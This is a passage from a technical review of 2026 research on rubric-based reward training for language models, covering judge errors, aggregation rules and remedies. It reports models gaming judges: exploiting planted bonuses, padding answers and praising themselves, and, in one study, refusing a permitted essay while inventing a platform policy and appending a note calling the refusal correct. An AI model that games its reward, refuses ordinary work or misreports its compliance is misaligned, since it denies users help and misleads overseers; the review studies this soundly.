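In 35% of these cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. For example, if the criterion is "says to avoid aspirin", an answer that advises asking a pharmacist about painkillers might pass because a knowledgeable reader can guess what the pharmacist would say, even though the patient may not be able to.

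The remaining 29% were imprecise matches. For example, a criterion might require an explanation that regular blood tests measure how long the blood takes to clot. An answer that says "you will need regular blood tests" is on the right topic but doesn't explain what the tests measure.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that rubric-based grading has weaknesses that are not specific to one model. One of the changes that Roy and colleagues allowed, splitting a compound criterion in two, would help only with the first type of mistake.

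### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the trained model itself that it had stopped improving. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the model finds those answers, first with the rubric in view and then without it. The difference, averaged over words (strictly, over tokens), is the self-internalization gap:

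gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop training.

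Choosing the stopping point by the gap had a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three model sizes, it gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by the training judge's score gave a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below. The gap would be more useful in runs that decline more steeply after the peak.

When shown the rubric, the untrained model received 75% of the available credit in medicine. After training with the weak judge, it never received more than 38% without seeing the rubric. Much of what rubric training teaches is therefore which things to mention, rather than new medical knowledge.

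The gap compares the model's ordinary answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't measure anything the rubric omits. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the last check, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

### When the rubric is incomplete

To test whether that would have been good advice, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

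The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts, which were not used in training.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
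| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

A stronger judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Whether training with the weak judge made the model worse depends on the measure. The model improved on the panel's rubric scores and on HealthBench, so no reward hacking took place under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, but it became far worse by the rubric-free ratings.

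The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model only about 57% of the time, excluding ties. Answers to those prompts also grew less during training, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times for the main test prompts. This is a more likely reason for the weaker effect than the one Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, which is that HealthBench's rubrics penalise faults more. Those rubrics weren't used in training, and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so they can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less.

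Length also makes the fall in factual correctness harder to interpret. The judges' instructions base that score on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer nearly three times as long will contain more false claims even if each claim is as reliable as before. That seems to be roughly what happened. When the model met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers to the same prompt tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The count still matters, because a patient can be harmed by one wrong dose even if the twenty statements around it are correct. But the result doesn't show that training made the model's individual claims less reliable.

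### Contents are easier to list than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward content, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria, which penalise faults, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 26% to 60%, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor. A model can add such advice to almost any answer without any information about the patient's problem.

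Even careful rubric writers would produce some of this imbalance. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist could take a few minutes to list most of what a good answer should mention, but nobody could list every false or misleading claim or digression that an answer might contain. A broad criterion such as "contains no medical errors" avoids the need to list each error, but it gives the judge much more work, since the judge has to check every claim instead of looking for a single one.

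A broad criterion also works poorly as a training signal. If all 26 criteria have equal weight, it makes up less than 4% of the score, so an answer that adds two new points scores higher even if it also adds a false claim. Once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower its score. If all sixteen answers to a prompt contain an error, the criterion has no effect on that step of training.

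This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether training on a more balanced rubric would remove the harm. They also trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the figures.

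Later studies found similar results. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical data with a different judge. The share of presence-based criteria met rose by 15.0 percentage points and the share of absence-based criteria met fell by 3.2, almost exactly as in the earlier experiment. Answers grew from about 2,400 characters to 9,200, and a judge working without a rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers on only 3.1% of prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that medical answers scored higher but got worse in each of three training runs and at two model sizes, though it attributes this to how the criteria are added up rather than to what they omit.

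### Planting a bias and watching a model find it

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases, and nobody has a full list of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment called CHERRL, in which the researchers know the bias because they added it themselves. One judge grades an answer against the rubric. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is there. The model being trained receives the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

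They tried four features (specific words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself) on instruction-following tasks and health tasks. In six of the eight combinations, Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while the clean rubric score stalled or fell. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in the health tasks, probably because those features were too rare there for the model to come across them.

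The time the model took to find the bonus varied widely. The odds ratio in the table compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A value of 1 means no association, and a lower value means successful answers had the feature less often.

| Planted bias | Tasks | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
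| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The model exploited a feature sooner when good answers already tended to have it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality makes such a feature more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence, but the pattern fits causal Goodhart. It also makes criteria harder to choose, because a feature that goes with good answers seems reasonable to reward but may also be the one a model learns to fake first.

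The hacking damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Its score on IFBench, which tests this ability, fell from 31.7 to 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise, but rose to 33.3 after training with no planted bias. Arena-Hard's model judge still scored the self-praising model higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bias.

A planted bonus of 0.5 is cruder than most real biases, but self-praise also arises without one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims to have satisfied the rubric as training went on, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. By step 600, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric score could no longer be used to distinguish between those answers.

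CHERRL can also be used to test methods for detecting hacking. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs but not the information about the planted bonus. By comparing early answers with later ones, the agent detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps in five of them. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six. The change over time reveals the hacking, because a single answer that praises itself may just look confident.

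### Judges that reason before they score

If judge errors are the problem, a judge that reasons before it scores might solve it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, treating its scores as the truth, and had it grade a large set of answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those grades, either directly or after reasoning, and used these models as judges to train language models.

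Before that training, the smaller judges looked about equally good. The table gives their agreement with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect.

| Smaller judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | low by the end |
| 8B, taught to reason without seeing the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | low by the end |
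| 4B, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | high by the end |
| 8B, taught from the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | high by the end |

Agreement on ordinary answers therefore predicted training results poorly. Two judges with an agreement of 0.86 had opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, and neither did giving the judge a rubric, even though the gold judge had written it.

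Liu and colleagues discovered only when they read the answers that the reasoning judges had not solved the problem. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note saying that the refusal was correct, and invented a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave high scores to answers of this kind. All of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected used the same strategy.

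Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it. The trick also worked on a judge the model had never encountered. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, this model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Models based on Qwen scored much lower there, so the result may depend on the starting model.

This looks like adversarial Goodhart, which the 2022 experiments did not cover. But a model with 8 billion parameters found this behavior by trial and error, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it intended to deceive anyone.

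GPT-OSS-120B was also the strong training judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, where it seemed hard to exploit. But their medical runs ended before step 500, while the Llama model's scores began to climb quickly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but the exploitation rate under the strong judge might not have stayed steady in a longer run.

### Should rubric-free judgment be the standard?

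The claim that rubric training made the medical answers worse rests mainly on judgments made without a rubric. These are useful because a judge with no checklist can object to anything, including faults that nobody thought to list. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges from three companies each preferred the untrained model on between 68% and 73% of prompts. Grading against criteria also supports the claim. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, trained medical models did worse than the untrained one on physician-written criteria that the training had not used.

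But the rubric-free judges still applied a short general rubric in place of the training rubric. Their instructions listed five qualities to score before giving an overall rating, and two of these, conciseness and relevance, penalise long answers. The judges were also instructed to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is sensible for medicine, but it describes almost exactly the difference between the two models.

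Ryu and colleagues note that rubric-free win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One of their trained models beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts when the judge was given the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues had used, and on 88.6% when it was given a different set. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the model trained on the ordinary rubric score did under the second set, so it is unknown whether the reversal would still have occurred.

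The choice of judge matters too, at least outside medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judge models to compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
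| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The two judges disagreed almost completely in science. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse by this standard. The evidence that it can make them worse is strongest in medicine, where both judges agree.

People are the final judges of what users value, and there is little evidence from them here. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human experts only on whether an answer met a given criterion. They did not check whether doctors or patients would share the panel's overall preference for the shorter answers. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, judges without a rubric picked the answer that people preferred only about 69% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the judges could still be consistently biased towards one style.

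Rubric-free judgments are therefore more useful as a warning than as a measure of quality. If they worsen sharply while the rubric score rises, a developer has good reason to stop and have experts read the answers, whichever judge turns out to be right. They can serve as a warning only while they are kept out of training. Liu and colleagues used judges that mostly gave one overall score without a checklist for each prompt, and the models trained on those scores learned to exploit them too.

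## Training experiments on how criteria are combined

A judge can grade every criterion correctly and still give a high score to an answer that fails a decisive one, because in a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can offset the loss. For example, an answer about chest pain that never tells the patient to call an ambulance can recover most of the lost points with sound advice on diet and exercise. Several research groups have therefore changed the rule that combines the criteria.

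### Adding criteria up or grouping them

Suppose the rubric for the chest-pain question has ten equally weighted criteria in three groups. Four are about the emergency, including the decisive one about the ambulance, three are about possible causes, and three are about the tests a hospital will run. Answer 1 meets every criterion except the decisive one. Answer 2 meets all the criteria on the emergency and the causes but none on the tests.

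| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Whole groups only | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Under the second rule, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Answer 1 then loses credit for the whole emergency group, and the ranking reverses.

Grouping also changes what a model gains from improving on one criterion. Let pⱼ be the probability that the model meets criterion j, and assume that it meets the criteria independently. The rise in expected score for each unit rise in the probability of meeting criterion i is

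under a sum: wᵢ / W

under grouping: (Wₖ / W) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group

Here wᵢ is the criterion's weight, Wₖ the combined weight of its group and W the total weight. In the example, meeting an emergency criterion always adds 0.1 under a sum. Under grouping, it adds 0.4 × 0.3³, or about 0.01, if the model meets each of the other three only 30% of the time, and 0.29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Grouping therefore gives almost no reward for meeting a criterion when the rest of its group is unmet, but a large one when that criterion completes the group.

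The rule doesn't account for which criterion is decisive, so Answer 1 would lose the same 0.4 for missing a trivial criterion in the emergency group. A model that rarely completes a group also earns little for meeting some of the group's criteria, even if one of them is decisive.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most detailed test of compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, using a weighted sum as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, then graded answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

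Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline happened early in training. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it on 300 of the questions, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

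One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the message. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. The second requires it either to ask for the information it needs or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

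These figures depend on how DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physician criteria. On a set that physicians had also graded, it scored 0.62 for agreement with them, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 compared with the physicians' 0.57, which is a concern in a study of overlong answers.

### Testing the reward before any training

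The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, groups the criteria before training starts. A language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which describes something that makes the answer fail the whole group, whatever else it contains. The judge returns one verdict per group, and each group carries the combined weight of its criteria.

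For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that offers only harmless explanations fails the group on causes. However, strong results in other groups can still make up for failing one. Possible causes count twice as much as recognising the emergency, and an answer that misses the emergency altogether can still earn 75% of the total weight.

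To see what each reward encourages, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100. The middle column shows results for the original criteria, grouped but not reworded.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
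| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item scored about six points higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, but it did not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, which was 0.8 points with grouping and 0.9 without. This is probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had little credit left to lose. Answer 1 in the worked example lost 0.4 because it was otherwise complete, which is rare early in training.

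### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers then retrained the smaller model with various changes to the reward or the training. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria count more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
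| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length was an obvious possible cause of the lower appropriateness, because training had made the answers almost four times as long, and some developers now penalise long answers on HealthBench. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. This doesn't rule out length as part of the cause, because the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. At this model size, answers averaged fewer than 5,000 characters in every reinforcement learning run that kept appropriateness above 45. However, ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters,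 so long answers can differ in appropriateness.

The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting or duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. It had no visible benefit. With larger weights, the model loses more credit for missing a critical criterion, but each criterion is still credited separately, so the model can still gain credit by meeting the easy ones.

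A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness but erased most of the gain in coverage. Weaker penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. The penalty worked better with ProRubric: at a quarter of the strong penalty's strength, the combination scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would beat the weighted sum by at least five points of appropriateness under the strong penalty, but it led by only 4.3.

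To check the data, they fine-tuned the model on answers that RubricHub had released for its own prompts, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. This model reached 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric's score on HealthBench, so the prompts and criteria alone don't cause the collapse. The result also fits the theory that choosing among a few finished answers applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning, although the comparison also depends on who wrote the answers. Outside medicine, fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions by 12 points.

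The control for the judge is less complete. GPT-5.6-luna, grading the same finished answers, ranked the models in nearly the same order and also put the model trained with the weighted sum far below the untrained model. But every run with a rubric reward used the same training judge, Doubao-mini, and there are signs that the model exploited it. A judge from the same family also graded answers on the physician criteria. The share of all positively weighted criteria that this judge passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected was 27.5% for the untrained model's answers and 44% to 46% after training with the weighted sum. Judge errors may therefore account for some of the collapse, as they did in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

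### One score for the whole checklist

The holistic score in the table comes from a method that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall in their own medical and scientific experiments. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

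In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this simple method did as well as ProRubric in medicine. With the larger model, it scored 47.6 for appropriateness, against 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. So the benefit doesn't depend on dividing criteria into groups or on hard pass marks. Giving ProRubric's groups partial credit also made almost no difference. The successful variants all avoid having the judge score a criterion alone and add it to the total.

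It is hard to tell why holistic scoring works, because it changes how criteria are combined and may also bring in qualities that the rubric omits. A judge asked for an overall rating can mark an answer down for being repetitive or confusing even if the checklist mentions neither.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction, using a judge that gave each story a single score for a fixed rubric. The training reward rose steadily, but the model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at 55% to 65%. They argue that when one score covers many criteria, it is hard for the model to learn which one it has failed.

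Their alternative adds one criterion every 100 steps. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair of stories written for a prompt, and a story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300, and in a separate test people preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

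This reward is still a weighted sum, but training on it did not produce the medical collapse. On HealthBench's physician-consensus questions, the source of the appropriateness score, the method improved on the untrained model by 25.4%. The two studies are only loosely comparable, since they used different judges and criteria, and pairwise comparison changes the reward in other ways. For instance, if every answer meets a criterion, a yes/no check scores them all equally, but a judge comparing them can still prefer the one that meets it better. Still, the result shows that a weighted sum doesn't always make medical answers worse by the physicians' standard.

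### The sum or the missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to faults that their rubrics left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes its reversal to combining the criteria in a weighted sum. The cleanest evidence comes from training with the original criteria grouped but not reworded. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and the worst of its three runs beat the best of the three that used a weighted sum. The way criteria are combined therefore matters in itself, but about two-thirds of the loss remained.

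ProRubric recovered slightly more, 10.8 points. Its failure clauses make it harder to isolate the effect of how criteria are combined, because they add content as well as changing the arithmetic. For example, the original checklist didn't forbid needless tests, so recommending one didn't lower the weighted sum. A clause that voids a group for such a recommendation fills that gap. Removing only the clauses with explicit wording about failure lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

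The researchers also added one criterion to every checklist, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric gave 43.1. The new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria, so some improvement was to be expected, and the researchers don't count it as part of their method. But grouping and the new criterion seem to work largely independently, which suggests that more than one of the explanations is right.

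Neither remedy restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. ProRubric left it 17.3 points lower while raising coverage by 8.4 points. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off, since the untrained model writes cautious answers that fail most of the detailed requirements. They also say that ProRubric balances the two qualities better than the weighted sum does, which is well supported because ProRubric scored higher on both measures. But the trade-off is avoidable, because the model fine-tuned on released answers improved on both.

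It is also unclear whether users would prefer the ProRubric model to the untrained one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna each judged pairs of medical answers without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 33% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 80%.

### Where the collapse did not occur

The same researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. To compare them, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user, avoiding redundant material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change in this score after training. The last column uses the weighted-sum reward before training, and divides the reward for naming an item by the reward for adding real but unrequested content.

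| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Payment for naming, relative to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 32% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −8% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 13% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 7% |

Results were worst in medicine, where a model could also most easily earn credit by mentioning things. The science results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The science criteria require steps such as deriving a threshold energy, and 195 of 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. But the weighted sum still gave 10.8 points for correct but unrequested material, so the model learned to write more of it.

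In science, grouping the criteria verbatim, scoring them holistically, and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The claim that the combining rule causes the collapse therefore has much less support in science than in medicine.

The two judge models disagreed sharply about the science answers when comparing them without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, yet almost none of the answers it chose passed its own check for redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. The judges disagreed because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the trained answers' greater completeness than to their extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did the opposite. Most of the fall in dialogue, where both judges preferred the trained model, also came from redundancy. Whether these two models got worse depends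 on how much a reader minds extra text.

For some tasks, the user wants extra text. On ResearchQA, which tests how completely an answer surveys the scientific literature, the weighted sum scored higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1. ProRubric still scored slightly higher on average across seven benchmarks from all four subjects, 46.9 to 45.6.

The improvement in writing remains unexplained. The subjects also had different kinds of rubrics. Science had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32 positively weighted ones. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's form.

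### The costs of all-or-nothing scoring

Requiring whole groups of criteria to be met reduces the number of possible scores, from eleven to six in the worked example, which makes ties more likely. Ties are a problem because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. When ProRubric put all its criteria in a single group, 63% to 66% of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a more extreme case from document search, where a hit-or-miss reward left only 6.5% of sets with any difference in reward.

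Yes/no verdicts discard useful information. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced each yes/no verdict with the judge's confidence that the answer met the criterion. On one dataset, adding up the confidence scores put every answer to a prompt in the right order for 75.3% of prompts. Adding up yes/no verdicts did so for 31.4%, partly because the totals often tie.

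With confidence scores, equal weights no longer give criteria equal influence. If a judge has high confidence about whether an answer mentions aspirin but low confidence about whether it sounds urgent enough, the aspirin criterion moves the total more. Using the correct labels to equalise the criteria's influence made the ranking worse, at 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in the low-confidence scores. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could add to the difference between two answers' scores.

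All-or-nothing scoring also makes each judge error matter more. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for questions about images that was right on 95.0% of criteria. It got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, even though each answer had only about three criteria. If errors were independent and as common on satisfied criteria as on unsatisfied ones, a judge with that accuracy would wrongly fail 30% of groups of seven satisfied criteria. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict on a whole paragraph, so errors don't accumulate this way, but one wrong verdict still makes the entire group's score wrong.

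Yu and colleagues nevertheless use a strict rule. They set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so that extras can't make up for essentials. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than models trained on checks of the final answer alone. The two methods differed in several other respects, so we can't credit the gain to this rule.

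Direct comparisons of strict and lenient scoring have given conflicting results. For instruction-following tasks, *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) distinguishes a strict reward, given only to answers that meet every constraint, from a lenient one based on the share of constraints met. *AdvancedIF* (2025) tried both in training. Scores on its benchmark rose from 51.4 before training to 58.1 with the strict reward and 53.6 with the lenient one. But the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which is the same rule the strict reward uses. On instructions that carry over from earlier in a conversation, the lenient reward did better, at 64.4 against 56.4.

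Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, found that a strict rule did worse than a plain sum. They mark which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence, for example, should depend on the facts being right. Their strict rule removes the dependent credit entirely when the judge thinks the condition fails. Their softer rule keeps a share of it:

share kept = q + (1 − q)λ

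Here q is the judge's estimated probability that the condition holds, and λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. If q is 0.5 for a strong prerequisite, the dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 on three rubric benchmarks with the plain sum, 64.0 with the strict rule and 72.6 with the soft rule. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict rules remove deserved credit when the judge is unreliable. Where human annotators had confirmed that the condition held, the strict rule kept 23% of the dependent credit and the soft rule kept 65%.

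This conflicts with the medical experiments, where strict grouping beat the sum on both measures and partial credit added nothing. The judge may explain part of the difference, since Lv and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge in training, and a model that small probably makes more mistakes. They also measured success more narrowly, because their benchmarks grade answers against rubrics, and the people who preferred the soft rule's answers in 73% of decided comparisons were also judging fit to the rubric.

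Rewriting each criterion to state its own conditions, and then using a plain sum, produced about half the soft rule's improvement. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit by wording criteria more carefully, without changing how they are combined. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make up for a criterion the rubric omits.

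## Repair experiments: does adding or changing criteria narrow the gap?

The obvious remedy for missing criteria is to add them. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking gives a general reason to expect this to work. Under their proxy compression hypothesis, reward hacking happens partly because scores discard information. When very different answers get the same score, training favours whichever is easier to produce. Richer signals, including rubrics, give different scores to more of these answers, which Wang and colleagues conclude "systematically narrows the mathematical loopholes" open to a model. They also recommend limiting optimisation and updating the judge, so they don't claim that a richer rubric is enough.

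The survey supports this conclusion with a list of methods, but it doesn't compare shorter rubrics with longer ones. A new criterion closes a loophole only if it gives different results for two answers that the old rubric scored the same. For example, twenty more criteria about which facts to mention can't separate a concise answer from a padded one that mentions the same facts. "Adding criteria" can mean writing more of them, dividing broad ones into finer ones, writing ones of a different kind, or changing them during training.

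### More criteria

Gunjal and colleagues varied the number of criteria while keeping the model and prompts the same. A language model used reference answers to write rubrics for about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on different parts of these rubrics, then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts using criteria written by physicians.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
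|---|---|
| Essential ones only | 34.9% |
| All | 37.2% |
| All except those about faults | 37.2% |
| All, without labels of importance | 38.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues found that using every criterion raised the score by 2.3 points over using only the essential ones. Replacing a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating with a rubric made a much larger difference, since a model trained on those ratings scored only 23.9%. The essential criteria alone therefore gave most of the benefit. The 2.3 points may also be partly chance, because a very similar run elsewhere in the paper scored 35.9%. The test prompts and criteria were new to the model, but the researchers did not repeat this comparison with a judge that worked without a rubric.

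Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. They report that relying on a single rubric risks exploitation, but that adding rubrics indiscriminately brings "only marginal gains". They give no figures for either claim, and they counted whole rubrics for different tasks, not criteria applied to one answer.

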